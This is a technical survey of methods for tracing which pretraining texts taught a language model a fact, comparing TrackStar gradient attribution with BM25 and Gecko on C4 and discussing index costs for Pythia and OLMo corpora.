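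TracIn sums over the steps in which the model trained on a text, so the exact score of an unseen text is zero. In practice, researchers sum over a few fixed checkpoints instead, which gives a score for any text, whether or not the model trained on it.

The Wikipedia pool is still useful. It has sentence-level labels, which C4 lacks, so researchers can compute MRR and recall without judging each retrieved passage. All the methods rank the same texts, so none gains an advantage from searching a different collection. BM25 also stayed ahead of TrackStar on MRR when Chang and colleagues searched C4 itself.

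To find out whether a pool's sentences belong to the training text, an evaluator can search for them word for word. Joo and colleagues did so for OLMo 2, whose pretraining corpus is public. They started with 3,254 facts from a March 2022 copy of Wikipedia and required each fact to pass three steps:

1. They looked in the fact's source article for sentences that name both the subject and the object, including under other names.
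2. They ran a program that extracts facts from text over each sentence and kept the sentence only if the program found the same fact again.
3. They searched OLMo 2's corpus for an exact copy of the sentence.

Only 1,303 facts, or 40%, passed. The other 60% aren't all missing from the corpus, since a fact could fail at any step and the search would miss a reworded sentence. OLMo2-7B answered 47% of the questions about the facts that passed and OLMo2-32B answered 63%, so an exact copy in the corpus doesn't mean that the model learned the fact. Joo and colleagues make the same point about their own filter, which shows only that the model had a chance to learn.

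Searching a sample of the corpus takes less compute than searching all of it, but can't prove that something is absent. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how often names occur in OLMo 2's corpus from a random 10% of its documents. A sample of that size is suitable for estimating frequency, but it has a 90% chance of missing a sentence that occurs once in the corpus and a 12% chance of missing one that occurs in 20 different documents.

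Model developers run similar searches because an ordinary benchmark is spoiled if its test questions appear in the training data. *Dolma* (2024), which documents the corpus used for earlier OLMo models, reports a search that found entire copies of some popular benchmarks in the training data. In fact tracing, the candidate texts need to be in the training data, but the queries don't. If the corpus also contains the queries with their answers, the model may have learned the facts from those copies.

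Neither search shows whether a page would have taught the fact. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on the language model of that name, describes how the model's developers tested this. They retrieved useful pages for benchmark questions, confirmed in training experiments that adding the pages raised the model's factual scores, and then checked whether the pages were already in the corpus. A similar procedure could sort a fact-tracing pool into texts that the model trained on and texts that would have helped but were not in its training data.

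### Counting documents that name both entities

An exact search can miss every differently worded statement of a fact, so evaluators also need to measure how much evidence the corpus holds. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, count the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. A program first links each name in the corpus to a database entry, so that different names for the same person count together. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

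The count is rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one of the counted documents, chosen at random, for each of 300 questions and found that 33% held enough information to answer the question and another 27% held some relevant information. Even so, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model, rose from 25% to over 55% as the count went from ten to 10,000. To test for cause and effect, they removed from C4 the documents counted for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a new 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many such documents, and only a little on questions that had few, most of which the original model had already got wrong.

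The check has to count documents that contain both of a fact's entities. Kandpal and colleagues found that, among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents, the count of either entity alone no longer predicted accuracy. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports similar evidence for OLMo. It fitted a linear function to the model's internal step from a fact's subject to its object, and measured how often inverting that function gave an edit that changed the model's answer to a chosen one. This success rate correlated at 0.82 with the number of times the subject and object appear together, at 0.66 with the subject's count and at 0.59 with the object's.

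To choose their queries, Chang and colleagues sorted facts by joint count, the number of C4 passages that name both entities, and sampled up to 1,000 facts from each range. Of the 5,415 queries, 2,415 (45%) have at least 1,000 such passages. The Wikipedia pool contains only a small part of this evidence, with an average of 2.5 labelled sentences per fact. Even if only a third of the passages state the fact, as in the check by Kandpal and colleagues, C4 holds hundreds of statements for nearly half of the queries. For these queries, a single labelled sentence is unlikely to be the main source, whatever its rank.

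The counting method matters too. Chang and colleagues matched strings instead of linking entities, so a query about a place called "City" could seem to have a huge amount of evidence. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) measured such errors on a Wikipedia corpus with every entity mention marked, where "Buffalo" can mean the city or the Buffalo Bills football team. As a string search returned more results per entity, the share of correct ones fell as low as 27%, while a search by marked entity stayed above 97%.

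If a developer hasn't released its corpus, counts from another one can stand in for some purposes. Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the counts in five corpora, including 0.90 between C4 and Wikipedia. Facts that are common in one corpus therefore tend to be common in the others, so the counts can sort queries into rare and frequent ones, but they can't identify the training documents. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, warn that knowledge bases and similar sources typically account for less than 10% of a model's training data, and they count names directly in OLMo's corpus instead.

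### Single sentences and long web pages

A pool can state the right facts and still differ from the training data in form. The T-REx pool consists of single sentences, and C4 passages run to as many as 2,048 tokens. Chang and colleagues had to change TrackStar's settings to move from one to the other. Its Hessian approximation is a mixture of two matrices, one computed from the queries and one from the candidate texts:

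$$R=\lambda R_{\text{query}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{text}}$$

To reduce the weight of roughly the 1,000 strongest components that the queries share, Chang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that the two terms have about the same strength at the 1,000th component, which means that

$$\frac{\text{strength in } R_{\text{text}}}{\text{strength in } R_{\text{query}}}=\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

They used $\lambda=0.90$ for the T-REx sentences and 0.99 for C4, so the ratio $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ is 9 for T-REx and 99 for C4. They attribute the difference to length, since the gradient of a passage is a sum over its tokens and longer passages tend to have larger gradients. If they had kept 0.90 for C4, the query matrix would have had only about a tenth of the influence that their rule calls for, and passages that resemble the prompt template could have taken up many of the top results. Both values of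 $\lambda$ are approximate, because they tried only 0.50, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999.

Sentence pools also state facts more explicitly than web pages do. Chang and colleagues left out T-REx sentences that refer to an entity only by a word such as "she", because such a sentence doesn't state the fact by itself. Gottesman and colleagues marked 400 million mentions of entities in Wikipedia, and at least 82 million of them, or a fifth, could be found only by a program that links pronouns and descriptions such as "the team" to the names they stand for. They also found that models learn facts better when the text names the entities. A pool of self-contained sentences therefore leaves out a common and probably weaker kind of evidence.

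When the search finds an exact copy of a benchmark sentence in the corpus, an evaluator can test the effect of form directly by having each method score both the sentence and the whole page containing it for the same query. If a method ranks the sentence near the top of a sentence pool but the page far down a pool of pages, its score on the sentence pool is weak evidence of how it would do on the training data. BM25 needs the same test, because its formula divides by text length and a long page contains many words unrelated to the query.

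## Searching all of C4 for a model trained on it

Searching a model's whole training corpus avoids the text mismatches described above. Chang and colleagues searched C4 using a model trained from scratch on every candidate, and the candidates were whole web passages instead of single sentences. They scored all 365 million passages against 5,415 queries without first using a method that needs less compute to shortlist them. According to their review, earlier influence studies of models with billions of parameters had searched only a small sample of the training text, for fewer than 100 predictions.

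### The model and the queries

Chang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model for 187,000 steps, or two epochs (complete passes), on the English part of C4, which has 160 billion tokens. Passages average 438 tokens, with a maximum of 2,048.

The model correctly answered 32.4% of Chang and colleagues' full set of factual prompts, but about 71% of the 5,415 sampled as queries. The rate is higher for the queries because, in each frequency range from which they drew the facts, they included at most 100 that this model and two smaller ones all got wrong. The scores therefore mostly concern facts that the model knows, which suits a test of tracing but also makes saturation more likely.

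### Compressing one gradient per passage

TrackStar turns each text $z$ into a vector $G(z)$ and scores a passage by the cosine between its vector and the query's:

$$s(z,q)=\cos\big(G(z),\,G(q)\big),\qquad G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ is a sum over all the tokens of a passage, but only over the answer tokens of a query. It includes every parameter except the table that turns tokens into vectors.

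The optimizer correction divides the gradient by $\sqrt{V}$, where $V$ is the training algorithm's running estimate of each parameter's average squared gradient. Without it, parameters that have large gradients on almost any text would dominate a dot product. If one parameter's gradient is typically 10 and another's is 0.1, the first contributes about 100 to the product of two gradients and the second about 0.01. After the correction, each contributes about 1. The division has to come before the compression, which mixes the parameters together so that they can no longer be scaled individually.

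$P$ is a random projection, which replaces the 8 billion numbers with 65,536 random weighted sums of them. A single projection matrix of that size would have about $5\times10^{14}$ entries. Chang and colleagues avoided it by grouping the model's 32 layers into eight blocks of four and separating the two main parts of each layer, attention and the feed-forward network. That gives 16 gradient matrices, and they shrank each matrix $W$ from both sides:

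$$W\;\longrightarrow\;P_0\,W\,P_1^{\top}$$

Both random matrices, $P_0$ and $P_1$, have 64 rows, so each result is a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 numbers, and sixteen grids contain 65,536 numbers.

Projection preserves dot products on average but adds noise to each one. With an ideal random projection to $d$ numbers, the cosine between two unrelated gradients typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.004 here. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest is about 0.011 among 300 unrelated texts and about 0.023 among 365 million. Making the pool a million times larger therefore only doubles the cosine a true proponent needs to stand out from the noise.

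The two-sided projection can be noisier than the ideal one, though, and other evidence suggests that compression reduces accuracy. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) varied the size of TrackStar's compressed gradients in tests on GPT-2, a much smaller model. The rank correlation between TrackStar's predictions and the results of retraining rose from 0.13 to 0.26 as the stored gradients grew from 36 to 575 gibibytes.

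$R$ is the Hessian approximation, which Chang and colleagues computed from the compressed gradients. A full matrix would have 4.3 billion entries, so they kept only the 16 blocks that relate numbers within the same grid, which have 268 million entries. Multiplying by $R^{-1/2}$ shrinks the directions in which gradients are usually large. $R$ mixes a matrix from the passages with one from the queries, because the query matrix alone would exaggerate directions that are rare among the queries and, with fewer than 4,096 queries, would have no inverse.

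A toy example with two directions shows what the query matrix adds. Suppose the first direction represents the wording of the prompt and the second represents the fact. The query's gradient is (10, 2). A page of similar sentences about other places has the gradient (5, 0), and a page that states the fact has the gradient (1, 3).

| | Cosine with the query, before correction | After dividing the first number by 10 |
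|---|---|---|
| Page with similar wording | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Page that states the fact | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Experiments on fine-tuning data suggest that gradients follow wording this closely. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false and multiple choice. Gradients from two different benchmarks in the same kind of format had a cosine of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, compared with about zero for the same benchmark in two different kinds of format. These were short questions with answers, so the figures don't apply to web pages, but the queries in the C4 search also share fixed templates.

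The last step is unit normalization, which is part of computing the cosine. It matters more for C4 than for a pool of sentences because C4 passages vary more in length. The gradient of a 2,048-token passage can have 68 times the norm of a 30-token passage's gradient if the tokens' gradients all point the same way, and about eight times the norm if they are unrelated.

### An index of 87 tebibytes

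Chang and colleagues stored the compressed gradient of every passage. At four bytes per number, the size of this index is

$$365{,}000{,}000\times 65{,}536\times 4\ \text{bytes}\;\approx\;9.57\times 10^{13}\ \text{bytes}$$

That is 95.7 terabytes, or 87.0 tebibytes (units of $2^{40}$ bytes), so the paper's figure of 87TB is evidently in tebibytes. The uncompressed gradients would have taken up about 12 million terabytes.

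Building the index requires a gradient for every passage, which takes roughly as much compute as one training epoch, or half of the model's training run. After that, new queries take comparatively little compute. Because the Hessian correction comes after the compression, a new set of queries needs a new $R$ but no new passage gradients. The 5,415 queries required about two trillion cosines.

Reading the index from disk is then the slow part. Li and colleagues used a similar method on GPT-2 and found that loading the stored gradients took 96% of the query time. They propose storing each grid approximately, as the product of one column and one row. A 64 × 64 grid then takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096, which would shrink the C4 index to about 2.7 tebibytes. They tested this only on fine-tuning data, with up to 3.8 million examples, and leave pretraining scale to future work. The approximation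 might lose more information with TrackStar, because each of its grids combines four layers, while their tests compressed one layer at a time.

Another option is to store no index. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that includes the first public implementation of TrackStar. The library can also compute each passage's gradient, score it against a fixed set of queries and discard it, which makes compression unnecessary. But every new set of queries requires another pass over the corpus, which for C4 would mean another half a training run, so an index makes sense for anyone who expects to run more queries later.

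### Labelling web passages

Nobody has marked which facts each C4 passage states, so Chang and colleagues had a model label the passages. They used a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned to judge whether one text entails another. The procedure was:

1. Split the passage into sentences.
2. Take three consecutive sentences at a time and have the model score, from 0 to 1, whether they entail the query with its answer.
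3. Keep the highest score from any of these windows.
4. Count the passage as a true proponent if that score is at least 0.50.

A three-sentence window can capture a fact whose subject is named in one sentence and called "he" in the next. The ranking always uses the whole passage. Only passages near the top of a ranking need a label, since labelling every passage-query pair would take two trillion judgments.

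Chang and colleagues checked 100 passages that the model had marked as entailing the fact and 100 that it had marked as not entailing it, without knowing which were which. They report a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%. Fifty-four percent of the errors were "fuzzy" cases, in which the passage implies the fact but may not strictly entail it.

Taking the highest score over many windows could favour long passages. If the model wrongly accepted one irrelevant window in 200, a passage of 20 sentences would have a 9% chance of a false label, and a passage of 92 sentences would have a 36% chance. The search results suggest that the real error rate is much lower. Without unit normalization, the results often included long, irrelevant passages, yet only 1.5% of queries had a labelled proponent in the top ten. Most of the false positives in the hand check were therefore probably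 passages on the right subject.

### BM25 and Gecko change places

The table gives the results for the whole corpus. Gradient cosine is TrackStar without the Hessian approximation, and the gradient dot product also leaves out unit normalization.

| Method | MRR | Recall@10 (share of queries with a true proponent in the top ten) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 |
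| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 0.393 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 0.015 |

TrackStar ranked a passage stating the fact among the top ten of 365 million for about half of the queries, while BM25 did so for 85%. Labelling errors of 11% to 13% are too small to explain this gap.

Most of TrackStar's deficit in MRR comes from queries for which it found no true proponent. Dividing MRR by Recall@10 approximates the average reciprocal rank for queries with a true proponent in the top ten, giving 0.66 for TrackStar and 0.81 for BM25. When TrackStar finds a statement of the fact, it usually ranks it first or second.

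BM25 leads Gecko here by 0.051, whereas on the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences it trailed by 0.028. Three things changed between the two searches:

- **The labels.** The Wikipedia labels came from automatic links and name matching, and the C4 labels came from the entailment model. Name matching should favour BM25, so the new labels probably didn't help it, but the entailment model may have biases of its own.
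- **The text.** The Wikipedia pool held single sentences, while C4 holds whole passages. Gecko reduces every text to 768 numbers, which may lose a single fact in a long page. A rare name still counts in BM25's score, though less than in a short text.
- **The pool.** It grew about 19-fold, which added distractors but also many more statements of each common fact.

Chang and colleagues did not vary these factors separately, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one of them. On the Wikipedia sentences, rewording the prompts was also enough to reverse the ranking of the two methods. The labels would be the easiest factor to isolate, because the entailment model could relabel the top results from the Wikipedia search without computing any new gradients.

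TrackStar trailed both methods in both searches, with about the same MRR each time.

### What TrackStar returned instead of the fact

Sometimes TrackStar finds just what a reader would want. For the query that Jacques-Louis David was born in Paris, the conference slides by Chang and colleagues show a first result that opens by describing him as a French painter born in Paris in 1748. But the paper also lists the top result for ten randomly chosen queries, and only one of those, for the cast of the television series *Happily Divorced*, clearly states the fact. The next table gives examples of the other results, all ranked first:

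| Query and answer | Passage that TrackStar ranked first | Likely connection |
|---|---|---|
| Alemayehu Shumye died in: Addis Ababa | Biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a professor who writes on Ethiopia | Same first name |
| Lars Johansson speaks: Swedish | Family record of Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849 | Similar name |
| Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney | Page explaining that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw | Same relation |
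| Munich Symphony Orchestra originated in: Germany | Details of a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra | Same kind of subject |
| Thompson River is in: Canada | Profile of a painter from Thompson River who honours the Canadian First Nations | Indirect evidence |
| Cadillac was formed in: Detroit | Announcement of a podcast about comics | None apparent |

Chang and colleagues sorted the top ten results for each query by whether they state the fact or only contain the names involved. For facts with 100 to 1,000 mentions in C4, nearly 40% of the results state the fact and another 40% match at least part of one of the two names. Partial matches are more common for rarer facts. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may guess in such cases, for example by inferring a nationality from a first name. A passage about another person named Alemayehu in Ethiopia would support that guess.

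Across all queries, 62% of the results contain at least part of the answer's name. Such passages may make the model more likely to give that answer, whatever the subject. This would matter most for answers that are often right, such as "English" for a language or "New York" for a city. However, a single word of a name is enough to count, and the paper gives no comparable figure for randomly chosen passages.

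Some results supply one step of an inference. The passage about the Dutch poet's birth in Amsterdam, mentioned earlier, is the paper's main example. Such passages count toward MRR and Recall@10 only if the entailment model classifies them as entailing the fact.

Chang and colleagues also searched C4 for passages behind about 1,590 of the model's answers that had been marked wrong. For 28.5% of these answers, the entailment model found a supporting passage in the top ten. Many of the answers turned out to be right. For example, the model answered that Ricky Gervais works as an actor when the benchmark's answer was "comedian", and placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the benchmark's answer was Australia. For the rest, most of the retrieved passages matched only part of a name, which is consistent with the model guessing. This kind of search can therefore find errors in the benchmark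 as well as in the model.

Nearly all of these passages count as failures in the retrieval scores, even any that helped the model produce its answer. But some are noise, and a plausible connection isn't evidence of influence. Training on TrackStar's results raises the probability of the answer more than training on BM25's does, so the passages can't all be noise.

### How long pages hide evidence

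Unit normalization stops long pages from winning through sheer size, but it doesn't prevent the dilution described earlier, in which irrelevant text drowns out the evidence. Suppose that every sentence has a gradient of length one and that a sentence stating the fact has a cosine of 0.30 with the query. If the other 19 sentences on the page are unrelated to the query and to one another, the cosine for the whole page is

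$$\frac{0.30}{\sqrt{20}}\approx 0.07$$

Now take a page of 20 sentences that are all slightly relevant, each with a cosine of 0.10, and otherwise unrelated to one another. Their small contributions add up in the query's direction, while the rest partly cancels out:

$$\frac{20\times 0.10}{\sqrt{(20\times 0.10)^2+20\times(1-0.10^2)}}\approx 0.41$$

The page that doesn't contain the fact scores six times as high as the page that does. Chang and colleagues suspect this effect explains why TrackStar's results include the repetitive "available in" page described earlier and other long passages. They add that saturation may lower the scores of better passages, which would let such pages rank at the top.

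The fine-tuning experiments by Yu and colleagues show how far this can lower the rank of a document that contains the evidence. In one of their routing-rule tests, the standard loss gave the highest token scores to the names of the items being routed, and a document that taught the rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. When they switched to negative log-odds, the highest scores moved to the words that state the outcome, and the document rose to 12th.

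Their other fix, keeping only the highest token scores, is hard to combine with a stored index because one compressed gradient per token of C4 would need about 38,000 tebibytes, 438 times the size of the existing index. Quirke and colleagues' library supports token-level scores. A search that discards each gradient after scoring it would need almost no storage, but it would require a new pass over 160 billion tokens for every set of queries.

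## Searching the training data of Pythia and OLMo

Researchers who want to repeat the full search by Chang and colleagues on someone else's model can use Pythia or OLMo, whose developers publish the training text. Researchers have already searched trillions of tokens of OLMo 2's training text for exact wording. They have so far used gradient-based methods to score only a selection of documents, and how they choose those documents affects which method looks best.

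### What the developers have published

Pythia is a family of models trained on the Pile, a collection of about 800 gigabytes of English text. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) explains that the Pile combines 22 datasets and repeats some to give them more weight, so a model trains on Wikipedia up to three times. The developers also trained a second set of models on a deduplicated copy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used the standard models because the deduplicated ones did worse on its test. Anyone tracing facts has to search the version the model was trained on.

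The repetition also affects retrieval metrics. Identical copies of a text have identical gradients and identical BM25 scores, so they appear next to each other in any ranking. If one irrelevant Wikipedia article outranks the first true proponent, the reciprocal rank is 1/2, but it falls to 1/4 if the corpus holds three copies of that article.

OLMo comes from the research institute Ai2. Its original corpus, Dolma, has three trillion tokens, and version 1.7 takes up 11 terabytes uncompressed. OLMo 2 has a different mixture. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, give these sizes for the 32-billion-parameter version:

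| Stage of training | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training (a shorter stage on selected text) | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Fine-tuning | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

The last two stages make up less than 1% of the tokens, but a full search has to include them because the model could have learned a fact in either. Ai2 has since released Olmo 3, which has its own training data.

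He and colleagues counted names in Dolma 1.7 and compared the counts with the behavior of OLMo 2, which they describe as trained on Dolma. Dolma 1.7 overlaps with OLMo 2's training data but isn't the same, so the counts are estimates of how often the names appear in that data.

### Open models tested on other texts

Many attribution studies use an open model without searching its pretraining corpus. *DATE-LM*, for example, traces facts in Pythia but ranks only a few thousand texts that it used to fine-tune the model.

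Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, tested BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned version of a small BLOOM model. They turned the LAMA prompts into questions and had each method rank T-REx sentences. To show that the model could have learned the facts in pretraining, they searched its pretraining data and found 96.81% of the facts' objects. That is weak evidence, because a word like "Germany" appears in any large corpus, even one that doesn't state the fact in question.

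Their method beat BM25 on MRR and Recall@10, unlike most gradient-based methods in tests on Wikipedia sentences. The result depended on the damping, a small constant that makes the Hessian invertible. The method led at the smaller values, but at the largest it scored about the same as a plain gradient dot product. Anyone using it on unlabelled data would have to choose the damping without knowing which value works.

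Two searches of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no study that had scored every document in the Pile or Dolma with a gradient-based method. The searches covered only titles and excerpts, so they may have missed one, but recent papers suggest that none exists. Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for trillion-token corpora, and the compressed index of Li and colleagues has not yet been tested on pretraining corpora.

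### The cost of a gradient index for three trillion tokens

The index that Chang and colleagues built for C4 gives a rough idea of the cost. Dolma has about 19 times as many tokens. At C4's average of 438 tokens per passage, its index would take up

$$\frac{3\times10^{12}}{438}\times 65{,}536\times 4\ \text{bytes}\;\approx\;1.8\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

or about 1.6 pebibytes (a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes). The same calculation for the other corpora gives:

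| Corpus | Gradients to store | Size of index (tebibytes) |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (actual) | 365 million | 87 |
| The Pile | 460 to 610 million | 110 to 145 |
| Dolma | 6.8 billion | 1,630 |
| OLMo 2 pretraining text, split into 438-token passages | 10.4 billion | 2,490 |
| OLMo 2 pretraining text, one gradient per document | 3.1 billion | 735 |

Assuming three to four bytes of text per token, an index of the Pile would be less than twice the size of the C4 index, so storage alone doesn't explain why nobody seems to have run such a search for Pythia. OLMo 2's training documents average about 1,500 tokens, so storing one gradient per document saves space, but it further dilutes the evidence in long texts.

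Computing the gradients also takes a lot of time. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) reports 0.247 seconds per training example for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on a single Nvidia B200 chip. At that speed, 6.8 billion passages would take one chip about 54 years, or a thousand chips about three weeks. The timing comes from fine-tuning examples, which may differ in length from web passages.

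The search then has to read the whole index for each batch of queries. In Li and colleagues' test on OLMo-3-7B, searching a 1,639-gibibyte index for 1,000 queries took 782 seconds. At the same rate, searching the Dolma index would take about nine days per batch. Spreading the search over many machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work.

The column-and-row storage of Li and colleagues is one of two methods from 2026 that shrink the index. On OLMo-3-7B, it cut the index from 1,639 to 81 gibibytes and the query time from 782 to 36 seconds. Tail-patch scores, which measure the effect of the retrieved texts on the model, fell only from 0.546% to 0.495%. When Li and colleagues used some of the savings for a larger projection, which keeps more detail in each gradient, the score rose to 0.986% with an index of 647 gibibytes.

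Heo and colleagues reduce the precision of the stored numbers instead. Their method has three steps:

1. They use EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature to rescale the gradient of each weight matrix, and keep the directions in which the model's gradients are usually largest.
2. Within those directions, they apply principal component analysis to the training gradients, to find the smaller set of directions that preserves the most information.
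3. They store only the sign of each remaining number, which takes one bit, plus one shared scale for each weight matrix.

For example, suppose the numbers for one training text are 0.9, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.5. The index stores their signs (+, −, +, −) and the scale 0.5, their average absolute value. With a query of (1, 0, 0.5, −1), the exact dot product is 1.6, and the stored form gives 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.25. The error per number is large, but each sign takes one bit instead of the usual 16, so the index can hold many more numbers in the same space. In tests on OLMo 2, rankings from signs alone were about as good as those from 16-bit numbers.

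The table applies these sizes to three trillion tokens, again in 438-token passages:

| Stored form | Per passage (kilobytes) | Whole index (tebibytes) |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar, as used for C4 | 262 | 1,630 |
| TrackStar's grids, each stored as one column and one row | 8 | 51 |
| One-bit storage, small setting | 16 | 100 |
| One-bit storage, OLMo 2 32B with 2,048 numbers per weight matrix | 116 | 720 |

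An index of 51 to 100 tebibytes is about as large as the one Chang and colleagues built. The gradients would still have to be computed, and neither study shows that the smaller index would trace facts well. On OLMo 2, Heo and colleagues measured how closely their method's rankings agreed with those of uncompressed EK-FAC, using fine-tuning data for both the candidates and the queries. On GPT-2, which they were able to retrain, closer agreement went with better predictions of the effect of retraining (a rank correlation of 0.95 across settings). But a method can agree well with EK-FAC on a set of fine-tuning examples and still rank thousands of web pages above the right one in a corpus of billions.

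Their scores also lack unit normalization, without which the gradient dot product had an MRR of 0.003 on C4. Adding it should add no overhead, because the search can compute the length of the stored gradient from the existing index. That length is $\sqrt{\sum_u s_u^2 k_u}$, where $s_u$ is the stored scale for weight matrix $u$ and $k_u$ is the number of signs.

### Searching for exact wording

Searching for exact wording requires no gradients, and Ai2 runs it over all of OLMo 2's training text. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace, which takes a response from the model and finds the parts that appear word for word in any of 3.2 billion documents. It works in five steps:

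1. **Find the matches.** OLMoTrace finds every stretch of the response that appears in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A match may not start or end in the middle of a word, or run past the end of a sentence or line.
2. **Keep the unusual ones.** It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the response, rounded up. Five common words that each make up 1% of all text have a product of $10^{-10}$, and three rare words with a frequency of one in a million have $10^{-18}$, so the shorter match wins.
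3. **Fetch the documents.** For each match, it retrieves up to ten passages that contain it, chosen at random if there are more.
4. **Merge the results.** It joins overlapping matches into one and combines passages from the same document.
5. **Rank the documents.** It sorts them by BM25 score, with the user's prompt and the model's response together as the query.

The first step is the hard one, since checking every stretch of a response against 4.6 trillion tokens one by one would take far too long. OLMoTrace relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Take a corpus that consists only of "the cat sat on the mat". Its sorted list is:

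- cat sat on the mat
- mat
- on the mat
- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

Suppose the model writes "the cat slept". Alphabetically, this belongs between the last two entries. Sorting puts entries with the same opening words together, so the search only has to check these two neighbors to find the longest match. The entry above shares "the cat" and the entry below shares "the", so the longest match from this starting point is "the cat". OLMoTrace does this for every starting point in the response in parallel, then drops matches that lie inside a longer one, such as "cat".

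A binary search of a sorted list of trillions of entries takes about 40 steps, because each step halves the remaining range. Each step needs two disk reads, and the index is in 12 parts, so each token of a response needs about 960 reads. At 80,000 reads per second, the lookups for a 100-token response take about 1.2 seconds. On 98 real conversations with an average response of 458 tokens, the first three stages of tracing took an average of 4.46 seconds per response on a machine with no GPU.

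OLMoTrace can't find a document that states a fact in different words, however strongly that document affected the model. A match also doesn't show that a document had any effect. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the response or as evidence for it. They chose word matching because they assumed that similar texts are likely to have influenced the response, but they didn't test that assumption. They measured relevance instead, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judged 63% of the top-ranked documents and 55% of the top five to be relevant to the conversation.

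OLMoTrace works especially badly on the short answers in fact-tracing benchmarks because it looks for matches to the response but not the prompt. If the model answers "USA" to the question about Carleton College, the only match is "USA", and the third step picks ten documents at random from the millions that contain it. The search becomes useful when the model answers in a full sentence, because a phrase like "Carleton College is located in" leads to documents on the right subject.

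Using exact matches as labels would also favor BM25, because retrieving any paraphrase of a fact would count as an error. The name-matched labels for Wikipedia sentences favor BM25 in a similar way.

### Counting names in the whole corpus

Searching for names finds more wordings of a fact than searching for sentences. He et al. built a compressed index of Dolma 1.7 that takes up four terabytes, about a third the size of the text. Counting 100 entities with it took 20 minutes on 64 processors, while an ordinary text search took 20 hours. The counts show how often a name appears in the training data, but they don't rank documents.

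*LUMOS* uses counts of this kind to separate what was in OLMo 2's pretraining data from what wasn't. It matches entity names against the entire pretraining mixture, then has a language model write multiple-choice questions from passages about entities that are very frequent or appear exactly once. For comparison, it uses questions about events after OLMo 2's release. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly answered 80% to 83% of the questions on text in its pretraining data and about 44% of the questions on later events.

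The true gap is probably smaller because the filter described earlier also removes easy or guessable questions. It drops any question about later events that an OLMo 2 model answered correctly even once. The researchers acknowledge this selection bias and report unfiltered results separately.

Entities that appear only once in the corpus could be useful for evaluating fact tracing. If a name occurs in a single document, the model very likely learned whatever it knows about that entity there, so no annotator has to label the document as the source. A researcher could score any method by where it ranks that document among the other three billion. However, BM25 would nearly always rank it first, because no word is rarer than one that occurs in a single document, so the test would be fair only among methods that don't match words. The model also often can't state such facts. *LUMOS* reports that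 OLMo 2's internal activations distinguished correct from incorrect answers on rare facts 84% of the time, but that its actual answers were right only 54% of the time.

### Shortlists from a word search

Another approach uses a fast search to pick a small number of documents and computes gradients only for those. Grosse and colleagues did this in 2023, choosing the candidates for each query with TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25. They also compressed the query gradients so that one pass over the candidates could serve many queries. Bao and colleagues replaced TF-IDF with text embeddings, so a document can be selected without sharing the query's words.

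Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, studied the stated confidence of OLMo 2 models rather than their factual knowledge. They asked the models factual questions and then how likely their answers were to be correct, to find out whether the stated confidence came from training text about the subject or from text about confidence in general. For each question, they used BM25 to retrieve ten pretraining documents similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for a probability and the model's reply. They did the same for the fine-tuning data, then computed the cosine similarity between each document's gradient and the gradient of the whole exchange.

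Xia and colleagues compared every document about the subject with every document about confidence, then divided the number of comparisons the subject documents won by the number they lost. For pretraining data, this ratio was 0.75 for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 1.12 for the 7-billion-parameter version, which means the subject documents won about 43% and 53% of the comparisons. They conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. However, the ratios are close to an even split, and they are based on only 20 of about three billion pretraining documents for each question. A document that shaped the model's confidence but shares few words with either search could not affect the result.

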